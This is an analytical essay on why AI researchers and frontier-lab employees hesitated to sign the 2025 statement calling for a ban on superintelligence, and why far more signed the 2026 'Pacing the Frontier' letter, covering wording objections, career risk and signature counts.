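Some researchers objected that the statement included no clear mechanism for lifting the ban, but the published October text gives two conditions for lifting it. Instead of citing those conditions, Bagiński and Buteau replied that any ban can end by default once there is scientific consensus and grassroots support for ending it. They would hardly have described these as an unwritten default if the statement had already spelled them out. Another commenter said an "until" clause would be awkward to fit into a single sentence, although the October sentence contains one.

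The follow-up also distinguishes a longer, more detailed statement from the institute's, and suggests that the institute's text resolves many of the earlier objections. The researchers therefore probably declined to sign a different statement, or a draft without the conditions for lifting the ban. Some of them may have signed in October. Their reasons are good evidence of why people who favour a ban hesitate to endorse a short text about it, but they do not show that anyone rejected the 2025 statement.

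### Wording and omissions

Many researchers would have preferred to put the point in their own words, and Bagiński and Buteau think this is true of nearly every potential signer. They reply that any one person's preferred wording is probably shared by few others, if any, while a joint statement needs many people to sign the same words. This is a good answer to objections about style.

Others had already taken a public position and saw no need to endorse a summary of it. Bagiński and Buteau answer that politicians will not piece together expert opinion from forum posts. They also suggest asking whether the researcher would want to be removed from a list of people who had publicly supported a ban. Someone who would happily stay on the list has little reason to refuse to sign because it seems redundant. This test does not help with researchers who dislike the statement's wording, because a list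 based on their own public statements would not commit them to that wording.

Defenders of the statement reply to complaints about an ambiguous term by saying that a short text cannot make every distinction its signers care about. Changing the text later would also mean asking everyone who had already signed if they still agreed. That explains why organisers are slow to fix a flaw, but it is not a reason for a researcher to accept the flaw.

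People sometimes complain that a statement is imprecise when their real objection is to its demand. Altman criticised the 2023 pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Two months later he signed the extinction statement, which has only 22 words and hardly any nuance, but doesn't ask for a pause. The researchers whom Bagiński and Buteau approached had said they agreed with the demand, so their complaints about ambiguity were more likely to be sincere.

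Some would have signed if the statement had also mentioned their own concerns. Bagiński and Buteau reply that each addition would put off people with other priorities. The extinction statement raised the same problem. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a discussion from the day that statement was released, one commenter was surprised that the statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war but not with climate change. Others thought it was wise to leave climate change out, because many people would not rank AI alongside it and the comparison could have provoked both the American left and right.

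The commenter who raised the question argued that governments neglect pandemics and nuclear war, so a call to treat AI like those two dangers is not very reassuring. This goes beyond asking for a favourite cause to be added, because this kind of omission changes how much the signers are asking for. The reply that every addition loses signatures doesn't address that problem. The reply is convincing when the omission doesn't change the statement's meaning. Bill McKibben, a well-known climate campaigner, signed the extinction statement even though it left out climate change, the cause to which he had devoted his career.

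### Moving from facts to policy

Several researchers were comfortable giving their opinion on facts but thought that taking a position on policy required more deliberation. A commenter under Bagiński and Buteau's earlier post made the same distinction, agreeing that experts should declare that there is a catastrophic risk but not that they should call for a pause.

Bagiński and Buteau repeat that experts can prefer a ban to the race without claiming to know when the ban should begin. They add that if experts mention only the risk, politicians may conclude that the experts want more money or to be put in charge. Buteau recalls a policymaker pointing out that the extinction statement could be read as a request for research funding.

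The reply works fairly well against these researchers, since they had already concluded that a ban would be desirable, but it is weaker as a general rule. Someone who studies how AI models fail may have no special knowledge of treaties or inspections, and the public may give their opinion on a ban as much weight as their opinion on the models. A researcher could reasonably want to keep those opinions separate.

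Others said they were not really experts. Bagiński and Buteau agree that nobody should pretend to be one, and suggest listing each signer with the position they have actually held, so that readers can judge their expertise. That seems to solve the problem. A lack of expertise would have mattered even less in October, when the institute invited everyone to sign.

### Permanence, timing and exposure

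Some researchers would not support a permanent ban. Bagiński and Buteau reply that their statement never used the word "permanent", and that no politician can pass a law that later politicians cannot repeal. They want a ban at least as hard to overturn as those on human cloning, nuclear proliferation and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

The comparison with the ban on human cloning is not very reassuring to a researcher who fears that a ban on superintelligence would never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that moratoria on technologies tend either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans, like the one on human cloning. The essay says that proposing an indefinite pause is probably worse than proposing nothing at all.

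Bagiński and Buteau make a better argument in a footnote. They doubt that avoiding a delay justifies even one additional percentage point of extinction risk, unless the delay would be very long. Whether they are right depends on whose lives count. A 1% chance of killing about 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths, and roughly 60 million people die every year from all causes. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, an extremely generous assumption, a delay of about 16 months would lead to as many deaths as the additional risk. But extinction would also prevent future people from existing, and someone who gives their lives much weight would accept a far longer delay. The researchers who feared a permanent ban may have been less certain than Bagiński and Buteau about how to make this comparison.

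The published statement addresses the fear more directly by naming conditions under which the ban could end. One commenter instead suggested keeping Bushnaq's phrase "ban or pause". Under that wording, a pause could last indefinitely and a ban could be temporary, so people who disagreed about the duration could sign the same text.

Some wanted to wait for a catastrophe before asking for anything, often because they worried about using up political capital. Bagiński and Buteau cite the economist Milton Friedman's view that major policy changes usually come when skilful advocates exploit a crisis. A list of experts would be part of preparing for a crisis. This addresses the expectation that support will appear automatically after a disaster, but not the worry about political capital.

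Finally, some people did not want to put themselves forward. Bagiński and Buteau call this a fair preference and do not argue against it. They offer to make signing less lonely, for example by letting researchers promise to sign if people they name also sign, or once enough colleagues have.

### Why an imperfect sentence might be worth signing

Most of these replies rely on the argument about common knowledge. When researchers who favour a ban stay silent to avoid looking extreme, their colleagues take the silence for disagreement and stay silent too. They could all agree for years without finding out, unless they signed a public list.

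Suppose 180 of 300 researchers favour a ban, but each of them guesses that only 30 do. If 100 sign, the other 200 learn that their guess was far too low, and those who favour a ban find it easier to speak up. These figures are invented, although Bagiński and Buteau also assume, for a rough calculation, that there are about 300 serious experts. They guess that a statement would probably attract either fewer than 100 of these experts or nearly all of them, because each signature makes the next one easier.

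There is evidence that people once hid their concern about AI in this way. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was taboo and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that many people expressed concerns privately, despite a common belief that there were only "a handful of doomers." *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that Hendrycks saw the extinction statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The Center for AI Safety introduced the statement as a way to make such concerns easier to voice.

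But Krueger and Hendrycks were talking about fear of extinction, and support for a ban might be rarer. A list of signatures also gives only a minimum count of supporters. In the example, the 100 names would not show whether the other 200 researchers disagreed, had never heard of the statement or disliked a word in it.

A signature is good evidence of private agreement only if people can comfortably refuse, so pressure to sign would make the names less informative. A commenter under the earlier post predicted that once safety researchers were expected to take a public stance, colleagues would push them into statements more extreme than their views. Bagiński and Buteau had given grounds for this worry by urging their community to be deeply sceptical of the motives of people who joined a lab without speaking out. Buteau answered that they had never meant to force anyone to endorse something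 they didn't believe.

### Accuracy and brevity

Bagiński and Buteau accept that a researcher who believes the statement misdescribes their view has the strongest reason to refuse. They add that informing the public as effectively without signing might require writing a bestseller and appearing on many podcasts. They encourage researchers to ask whether a particular disagreement outweighs the benefit of making the main point widely known.

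They also argue that a sentence can be true enough without being strictly true. "The sky is blue" ignores sunsets and clouds, but it would be useful to say if powerful people were claiming that the sky was green. The comparison works when everybody understands what the simple sentence leaves out, but people who read a statement about superintelligence often don't know what its signers would have added.

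Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed the extinction statement. Two days after its release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered a low bar, but newspapers put the word "extinction" in their headlines. He concluded that he should have paid more attention to that word and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

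To readers of the list, Schneier's name was evidence of a fear he did not have. One such case does little damage among hundreds of names, but it shows that a list can spread a false belief about experts as easily as a true one. According to Meyer, Hendrycks told a reporter that the main message can get lost in longer statements and "people might object to small details", but short statements can also be misunderstood, as Schneier's misreading of a 22-word sentence shows.

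Comments under the earlier post show that people can disagree about how much a mild statement implies. A commenter named Leo wrote that racing to build superintelligence "before we know how to make it not kill everyone" seemed really bad, and that he wished "we could coordinate to not do that". Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher, thought this was obviously reasonable but much weaker than support for a ban, since even someone who opposed every government ban could agree with it. Another commenter thought the word "before" clearly implied that labs should not be racing now, and that Leo supported stopping them even if it required large sacrifices. The commenter conceded that if this reading was wrong, the sentence was so weak that it meant hardly anything.

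The 2025 statement is much less ambiguous about whether its signers want a ban. But Mowshowitz reports Ball's remark that a workable version "would not feel nice to sign". If Ball is right, the list of signers overstates support for any particular ban a government might adopt. It could still be an accurate count of people who oppose the race, which is all the context paragraph claims.

A researcher's duty to be accurate matters most when signing the statement would make readers believe something false about the researcher, and less when the statement describes their view accurately but incompletely. Researchers who want a ban and would only have added a paragraph on enforcement mislead nobody by signing. But if they support a ban only on terms that most readers would never guess, they have a good reason to decline, even if they could explain those terms in a comment box.

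### Asking researchers first

One commenter thought the organisers had worked in the wrong order. Researchers mainly care whether a sentence is true, while campaigners also care how it will sound in the press, so campaigners who write the text without first consulting researchers should expect refusals. The commenter advised asking the most important researchers what they would sign, then revising a draft until they had no major objections. Another commenter believed that scientific bodies write position statements this way.

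The first commenter believed, from memory, that the Center for AI Safety had spent a long time workshopping the extinction statement. There is little public evidence for this. Krueger said in his testimony that he "initiated" the statement, so at least one researcher was involved from the start. Roose reports that the organisers first shared it with a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached the labs, where some employees signed. Hendrycks kept it short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks or remedies could unite behind it, and he did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The organisers evidently thought hard about what experts would accept. None of these accounts mentions the organisers consulting researchers before writing the statement, or changing it in response to their objections, though they may have done either.

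The commenter who appears to be Buteau called consultation a great but difficult strategy, and believed that the Future of Life Institute had secured some of its major signatories before circulating the 2025 statement more widely. Recruiting famous people early does not give researchers a say in the text. But the wording is much easier to change before hundreds of people have agreed to it, and an early conversation with researchers might have revealed the worries about permanence and lifting the ban.

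Consultation can also remove the demand that the organisers care about most. The extinction statement avoided disagreement about remedies by leaving them out, and Meyer suspected that it appealed to lab leaders such as Altman in large part because it did not restrict their options. If the organisers of a statement on superintelligence had tried to satisfy the same people, they would probably have dropped the prohibition first. To keep it, they would have had to consult mainly researchers who already wanted a ban, the same group that Bagiński and Buteau approached with a finished sentence.

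## The position of safety staff at frontier labs

Most of the researchers whom Bagiński and Buteau approached worked outside the frontier labs. Very few people at the labs signed the 2025 statement. Late that year the Future of Life Institute looked for signers at eight AI companies and found six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI. No corporate leaders at those three companies had signed. The institute found no signers at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of z.AI, a Chinese developer of large models, had signed.

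### What the count measures

Fifteen signers are few for three companies with thousands of employees. Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher, had said in September that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked for every lab, including their own, to be shut down. The person he was arguing with, apparently Soares, replied that even 12 respected people at one lab would make the idea easier to discuss there, though no lab ended up with that many signers.

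The institute counted staff of every kind, so its figures do not show what share of safety staff signed. If a lab had 100 safety researchers and all six of its signers were among them, 6% of that group would have signed, and they would be much less isolated than six signers among thousands of employees.

The count is also early and approximate. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025, 17 days after the launch, so it missed anyone who signed later. SiliconANGLE (2025) noticed only two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic on the list on launch day, while the institute later counted ten. The Future of Life Institute announced in its October newsletter that researchers from Meta had signed, but a few weeks later it counted no signatories from Meta. Perhaps they had left the company, or the newsletter was wrong. The count may also omit employees who signed without naming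 their employer.

The Future of Life Institute used the count in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card on companies' safety practices. A panel of eight outside experts graded each company in six areas. Endorsement of the 2025 statement was one of ten indicators in the information sharing area. The institute listed it as a voluntary commitment, alongside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the safety promises companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

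The institute was therefore rating companies partly on their support for its own campaign. Another of the ten indicators recorded whether a company had answered the institute's survey. Russell, who had signed the statement, sat on the panel.

The signatures probably had little effect on the grades. Panel members could weight each indicator as they liked. They gave z.AI a C- for information sharing despite its chief executive's signature, and xAI, which had no signers, a C. Anthropic, which had six signers, got an A-, but it would have been odd to give it much credit for them, because employees who sign a petition as individuals do not commit their company to anything.

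### Leo Gao

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, is one of the few staff signers whose reasons are on record. He appears to be the Leo who argued against racing to superintelligence in a LessWrong comment. The comment led Nanda and another reader to argue about how much it implied. Leo wrote there that he had been "repeatedly loud and explicit" about his view.

Nanda believed Gao's real views were stronger than the comment. Another participant opposed any ban or pause but supported Gao's right to speak his mind, and wanted OpenAI and other labs to have a culture where employees felt free to do so. Gao was still at OpenAI in July 2026, when he also signed the letter on pacing AI.

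An OpenAI employee signed the statement and kept his job, but he had publicly said the same thing for years, so he risked little by signing. His case is a poor guide to what a colleague who had never spoken publicly about the danger would risk.

### Why so few signed

Safety staff at the same lab may have had different reasons for not signing. Some may not have heard of the statement, and others may have objected to its wording. People who dislike the idea of a ban may be more likely to join a lab, while others may join with an open mind and come to oppose a ban while they work there. Some may agree with the statement but keep quiet because they fear the consequences.

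We cannot distinguish between these explanations by counting signatures, but we could with an anonymous survey that followed the same employees for several years. The table shows what we would expect to see under each explanation.

| | Private view when hired | Private view after several years | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of a ban join labs | Mostly against | Mostly against | Few sign |
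| Staff come to oppose a ban | Many in favour | Fewer in favour | Few sign at first, though some may change back |
| Staff agree but are afraid | Many in favour | Many still in favour | Many sign soon afterwards |

Former employees are the easiest group to study, but those who resigned in protest were probably more worried than the colleagues who stayed. People who left for ordinary reasons, such as a move to another city, would be a better sample. A researcher would also have to ask about the statement's exact demand, since an employee may want slower AI development without wanting a prohibition.

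Nobody seems to have published a survey of safety staff's views on a ban, so the evidence is mostly individual statements. Nanda thought that many safety employees genuinely disagreed with shutting everything down, and he expected the group to remain divided even if half of it began to speak out. The OpenAI employee who answered Tegmark in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* also said plainly that he disagreed. Both men's views fit the explanation that opponents of a ban join labs, although neither said what he had believed before he was hired. Employees who agree with their employer can also speak more comfortably, so public discussions probably exaggerate how common such agreement is.

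Bagiński and Buteau warned that people who work in a lab can slowly adapt their beliefs to justify what they are already doing. They also described people who keep their beliefs but stop acting on them. Such a person would still favour a ban in an anonymous survey but would not sign the statement, even with nothing to fear. Those running the survey would wrongly conclude that this person was afraid to sign unless they also asked why the person had not signed.

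Staff can also come to oppose a ban for good reasons. A researcher who spends three years training models to accept correction might find the work easier than expected and so become less worried. Outsiders who see only the changed opinion cannot tell whether the research results or the researcher's salary caused it.

Some people move in the opposite direction. The former OpenAI and DeepMind employee who argued in September that quiet influence achieves little once believed in it himself. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Fortune (2026) noted that several researchers had left labs in this way over the past few years. These cases cannot show which change is more common, because the press reports resignations like Coxon's but not worried employees who gradually stop worrying.

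### The employee who was afraid to sign

The most direct evidence of fear is Tegmark's account of the employee who told him he would sign if not for "fear of how it would impact him professionally". Tegmark did not name the man or his company, or say what the man expected to happen. The account is second-hand and comes from the statement's chief promoter, but others have described similar worries.

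Buteau published an anonymised dialogue based on many private conversations with friends. In it, a lab employee refuses to say publicly that he would prefer an international agreement to the race. He talks mainly about losing face with his colleagues, then adds that he might be fired. Buteau answers that the refusal makes no sense, because asking for a rule that binds every company is more loyal than asking only one's own company to accept a burden. The employee agrees with the logic but says his colleagues would still react badly.

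The participant who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly. In hindsight, he often saw nothing specific that he should have been afraid of. For a time he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, but he was still scared of making people angry enough to fire him. If his experience is typical, a promise not to fire anyone may not make much difference.

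Staff at different labs may also face different pressures. The Anthropic employee who favoured a worldwide moratorium regularly said so inside the company and did not feel socially penalised for it, but would not have expected the same at other labs. Nanda doubted that a lab would fire someone for speaking out, because this could create a martyr. He was more concerned that senior managers would start to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. An employee who shared that concern might stay silent for the sake of other safety researchers rather than their own career.

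Nanda also thought that companies commonly restrict what staff tell journalists and podcast hosts, and that they might fire an employee who repeatedly gave inflammatory interviews against instructions. He considered an unauthorized interview much more serious than a provocative social media post. Signing the statement is probably closer to the post, unless a newspaper singles out the signatory and their employer. He advised audiences to assume that anyone who represents a large company in public is not fully speaking their mind. By that standard, outsiders should not take a safety researcher's silence about a ban as evidence of opposition to it.

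### The assurance and the reply

The OpenAI employee who refused to sign tried to reassure colleagues who were afraid to sign. He encouraged anyone at OpenAI who wanted to sign to do so, and did not believe they would suffer "any harmful professional consequences". He offered to talk to them privately. He also suggested that they check with colleagues who had signed a petition for SB 1047, none of whom had felt any pushback as far as he knew.

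SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI had opposed the bill, so employees who backed it were publicly disagreeing with their employer on a question that affected its business. That is a good precedent for signing the 2025 statement, but the bill would have let OpenAI keep building more powerful models under certain rules, whereas the statement calls for a ban on superintelligence, which the company openly aims to build. A manager could forgive an employee for backing the bill and still wonder why someone who supported the ban wanted to work there.

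The assurance was also one man's opinion, and he did not claim to speak for OpenAI. He seems to have given it sincerely, and he gained nothing from it, since he disliked the statement. But he might not have heard if a colleague had been quietly passed over for promotion.

A commenter welcomed the assurance but did not expect it to produce more signatures, guessing that employees were worried about "potential future climates" as well as the present one. A signature stays public after the managers who tolerated it have left. The signer may later apply to a different company, need a security clearance, or work under executives who regard the statement as an attack on the industry. Nobody at OpenAI in 2025 could promise how future employers or officials would react.

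The labs' later conduct gives staff some reason to discount promises about the future. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to reviewers for the July 2026 edition of the safety index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at certain danger thresholds. If a company can revise a published policy, its informal culture of tolerance can change too, in either direction. The labs seem to have become more tolerant by July 2026, when their own leaders signed the letter on pacing AI.

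### The record on retaliation

No lab is publicly known to have punished an employee for signing the 2025 statement. At Anthropic, at least, staff can speak bluntly about the danger. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. According to Fortune, he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But Anthropic openly acknowledges this risk, and Hubinger did not ask the government to prohibit the company's main project.

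Because so few people signed, the lack of known punishments is weak evidence that signing is safe. If each of the 15 had an independent 10% chance of being punished, a risk that would frighten most people, there would still be about a 21% chance (0.9^15) that all of them escaped. The calculation also assumes that every punishment would become public, but a smaller bonus or a less interesting assignment would probably stay private.

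The known disputes at OpenAI involve other kinds of conduct. In 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and said he had leaked information. He believed he was fired partly for writing a memo to the board about poor security, but OpenAI denied this. In May of that year OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It said it had never taken anyone's shares.

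A month later, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter that asked companies to be more transparent about the risks of AI. The current OpenAI employees who signed it withheld their names, evidently out of fear, even though they were asking for much less than a ban. Some staff who remembered those events in October 2025 may have declined to sign the superintelligence statement, which did not offer anonymity.

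Whistleblower policies would help these employees only a little. In the 2025 index, the institute credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with sharing more details of their policies, and urged z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to adopt one. Such policies typically protect people who report misconduct or a safety problem, whereas someone who signs a petition is only saying that the company's goal should be illegal. A lab that wanted to reassure its staff could promise in writing not to hold a signature against them, which is closer to what Bagiński and Buteau asked safety staff to push for.

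### Signing only if others do

Tegmark offered anxious employees a different kind of protection, a conditional signature. He invited them to e-mail him a promise to sign if a certain number of others from their company did, and suggested five, ten or whatever number they were comfortable with. The risk to each person falls as the list grows, because a company can't make life difficult for fifty employees as easily as for one.

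Suppose ten people at a lab agree with the statement. Ann will sign regardless of what the others do. Ben will sign once one other person has signed, Carla once two have, and so on up to Jack, who needs nine. Ann signs, so Ben does too, then Carla, and so on until all ten have signed.

Now suppose that Ben takes a job elsewhere. Ann still signs, but Carla needs to see two names first, and everyone after her needs even more, so the total falls from ten to one even though nobody else's opinion or courage has changed. An outsider who saw only Ann's name would probably conclude that hardly anyone at the lab agreed with her.

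Tegmark's offer would not have helped the nine people on that list, because even if he had known all their conditions, he could have found no group larger than Ann alone in which everyone was satisfied. The offer would help at a lab where nobody wants to sign first. If six people will each sign only if five others do, they could wait for one another forever. Once all six have told Tegmark, he can add their names at the same time, which meets everyone's condition.

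The institute counted six signers at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, so the number of colleagues someone required before signing could matter. A requirement of five would have been met at Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI, and a requirement of ten would not have been met at any lab. Campaigners made a related appeal to people who already agreed with the statement, pointing out that each new signature from a lab makes it less risky for colleagues to have signed.

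The arrangement requires employees who are afraid of being identified to give their names to the president of a campaigning organisation and trust him to keep them secret. It also depends only on the number of people willing to sign, when a junior researcher might care more about whether a respected team leader had signed. But the e-mails could provide some of the evidence missing from the signatures, because each would come from a person who agreed with the statement and did not want to sign alone. If Tegmark published how many he had received from each lab, without names, outsiders would have a minimum figure for the staff who had stayed off the list out of fear.

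### The argument addressed to lab leaders

Heads of labs have less reason than their employees to fear for their jobs. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* appeals to Musk, Hassabis and Amodei on the basis of their own remarks. Musk and Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could, and Amodei had said he wished there were more time. The writer sees "not much daylight" between these remarks and the statement.

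The post also accuses the three of a convenient fatalism, saying that they only occasionally mention wanting a slower pace and then insist that companies and countries could never coordinate. It argues that if they signed, each would know the others were willing, and none could as easily dismiss an agreement as impossible. The writer wants employees to press their leaders to sign, which is a lot to ask of people who may be afraid to sign themselves.

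The writer thinks Altman should sign too but expects him to be harder to persuade. In 2023 he urged senators to introduce federal licensing for AI, but by 2025 he was telling lawmakers that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership (Future of Life Institute, 2025). An appeal to the values he professed in 2023 is therefore less likely to persuade him now.

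The best defence of the leaders came from a commenter, who pointed out that the statement calls for a prohibition without saying that its signers would stop only if everyone else did. A chief executive who signed it and kept running his company would look like a hypocrite, even if he sincerely wanted a rule that bound all his competitors. The commenter wanted any commitment to be explicitly conditional on global coordination. People also dislike calling seriously for something they consider unlikely, and a petition gives them no way to add a second choice, as voters can in a ranked election when their favourite is unlikely to win.

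This is a flaw in the text, though a small one for people who can attract as much attention as Amodei or Hassabis. Any of the three could have signed and published a paragraph explaining that his company would stop when its rivals did, or written his own conditional statement and invited the others to join. Zhang signed while z.AI continued to train models, although his company was further from the frontier and received less scrutiny in the West.

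The post is less convincing when it treats wanting more time as almost the same as agreeing with the statement. An executive who wants two extra years for safety research may still intend to build superintelligence afterwards, even if the statement's conditions for lifting the ban, broad scientific agreement that it is safe and public support, are not met. Amodei and other lab leaders did sign a joint letter in July 2026, in which they asked Washington to help develop the means of slowing down but, as Fortune (2026) noted, did not ask any company to slow down yet.

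## Why far more lab staff signed a 2026 letter on pacing AI

On 28 July 2026, nine months after the 2025 statement launched, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. A copy of the list that akrolsmir made that day has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The Future of Life Institute had found only 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the 2025 list.

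### The request and the signers

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces the short letter in full. The signers write that AI could help create a much better future, but that this is not guaranteed. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and the signers see "a real risk" that AI's abilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control. They say society "may need the option to buy time", but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. They also say that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier.

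The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Altman and Hassabis were not on the launch-day list, although Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz found xAI's absence conspicuous.

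*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) puts the total at 1,324 by 2 August. The signers by then included Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence. He could sign this letter without giving up his company's aim of building safe superintelligence.

### Why the counts are not comparable

The institute counted only people who named their employer on a list open to anyone, and only in the first 17 days. The organisers of the 2026 letter sought out lab employees, and the letter was circulating before publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They also let people sign anonymously, and 267 of the 1,134 signatories did.

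Anonymity does not explain most of the difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 1,054 signers at launch. Even if all 267 anonymous signers had worked at those three companies, 787 would have signed by name, about 52 times the institute's 15. Part of the remaining gap comes from counting Google employees outside Google DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud.

The 2026 signers included recruiters, salespeople and a content producer as well as the heads of safety at several labs, so the total is not a count of safety staff either. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signers with the number of employees on LinkedIn that evening. He found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% overall. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the signers came from all of Google and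 the staff total evidently did not. Mowshowitz believes a much larger share of the best-known people signed.

Leo Gao of OpenAI signed both texts. Even if all 15 lab employees whom the institute found in 2025 had also signed in July, they would make up only 1.4% of the launch-day signers from those three companies. Nearly all the others had not signed in 2025, had signed after the institute stopped counting, or had signed without being identifiable as lab employees.

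### Which objections the new text removes

| Objection | 2025 statement | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined terms | The sentence does not define superintelligence or its development | The letter does not define "pace", but the request is only for tools |
| Lifting conditions | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | None, because no restriction begins |
| Enforcement | No mention | Developing the means of enforcement is part of the request |
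| Stopping alone | No promise that signers' companies would stop only if others did | The signers explain why companies will not slow down alone and ask for an international effort |
| Hostility to labs | The context paragraph complains about the labs' stated goal | The labs are under competitive pressure and need outside help |
| Career risk | Signers had to give their names | Staff could sign anonymously, and two employers endorsed the letter |

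The 2026 letter is still vague. Lauren Deason, a Meta engineer, wrote beside her signature that people would need "much more clarity" about what the ability to pace AI development means, but she signed because she supported international cooperation to define it. The OpenAI employee who rejected the 2025 statement had made a similar complaint, but he was worried about laws based on its undefined terms. Vague wording can do much less damage in a request for research into policy tools than in a ban.

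The letter postpones the dispute over when restrictions should be lifted. If governments acquire the tools, somebody will have to decide when to slow AI development and when to let it speed up again. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that using the tools would require rigorous evidence and "broad international consensus". Song wants this consensus before anyone slows down, whereas the 2025 signers want broad scientific consensus before anyone builds superintelligence. People who agree that consensus is essential could therefore still disagree about what companies may do until it exists.

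An OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy, quoted by Mowshowitz, opposed stopping AI development, promised to fight a permanent pause, and feared a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates". The 2025 statement sets two conditions of that kind. Viemccoy still called Pacing the Frontier the first letter of its kind that seemed meaningfully reasonable, because its signers asked government to do something that labs could not do alone.

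Some signers shared the worries about secrecy and concentrated power that had led others to oppose a ban. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced abilities into private systems, beyond independent scrutiny. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a newer AI company, wrote that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into too few hands. He signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis was sure to be a bad one. These concerns are a reason both to refuse a ban whose enforcement is unknown and to support early work on better enforcement.

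For lab leaders, the two texts differ most on the problem of stopping alone. The 2026 letter explained why their companies were still racing, so a chief executive could sign it and avoid the charge of hypocrisy. Critics found this too convenient. "They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down.

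Catalini's question is a fair one to ask of any plan that covers only American labs, but the signers asked for an international effort. Sinofsky's point applies more to Amodei than to a junior engineer, who cannot stop Anthropic. Anthropic had already answered that point when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

Other critics suspected that large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The Next Web called this "a charge, not a proven motive". Whatever the companies intended, their endorsement made it hard to treat signing as disloyal. Swante Scholz of Google even wrote under his own name that he feared his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

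### What the signers wrote

Only about 6% of the launch-day signers, 70 people, left public comments, and they probably had stronger views than the rest. Their comments are therefore better evidence of the range of reasons for signing than of how common each reason was.

Signatories often mentioned the speed of progress. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he instructed Claude, which ran experiments for him. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, said that the models did more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that he did not know whether this would level off. Max Kaufmann, also at Anthropic, found progress much faster than he had expected even a year before and was "quite scared".

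The Decoder observed that signing did not mean the signers agreed with each other, and their comments differed on what to do. Gao wanted countries and companies to coordinate a slowdown in order to survive, and David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that trying to control the pace could do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one.

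Only one of the 70 raised the possibility of a ban. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development", and that it would be prudent to prepare for either. He did not ask for a ban now. Anyone who wanted a ban could have said so in the comment box, although some may have kept to the subject of the letter or worried about their employers' reaction.

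John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help create common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in both countries and at every lab saw that the others also wanted to slow down. The 2025 organisers wanted much the same thing from their statement. Schulman and Klingner accepted the argument for a public list of names, and the July letter gave them a demand they could support.

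### Wording, and the people who changed columns

The best evidence that wording mattered comes from people who had criticised a ban. Ball had argued at length against the 2025 statement, but in July he was proud to sign the new letter. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for doing it. He had joined OpenAI since the earlier debate, so the change in wording may not fully explain why he signed.

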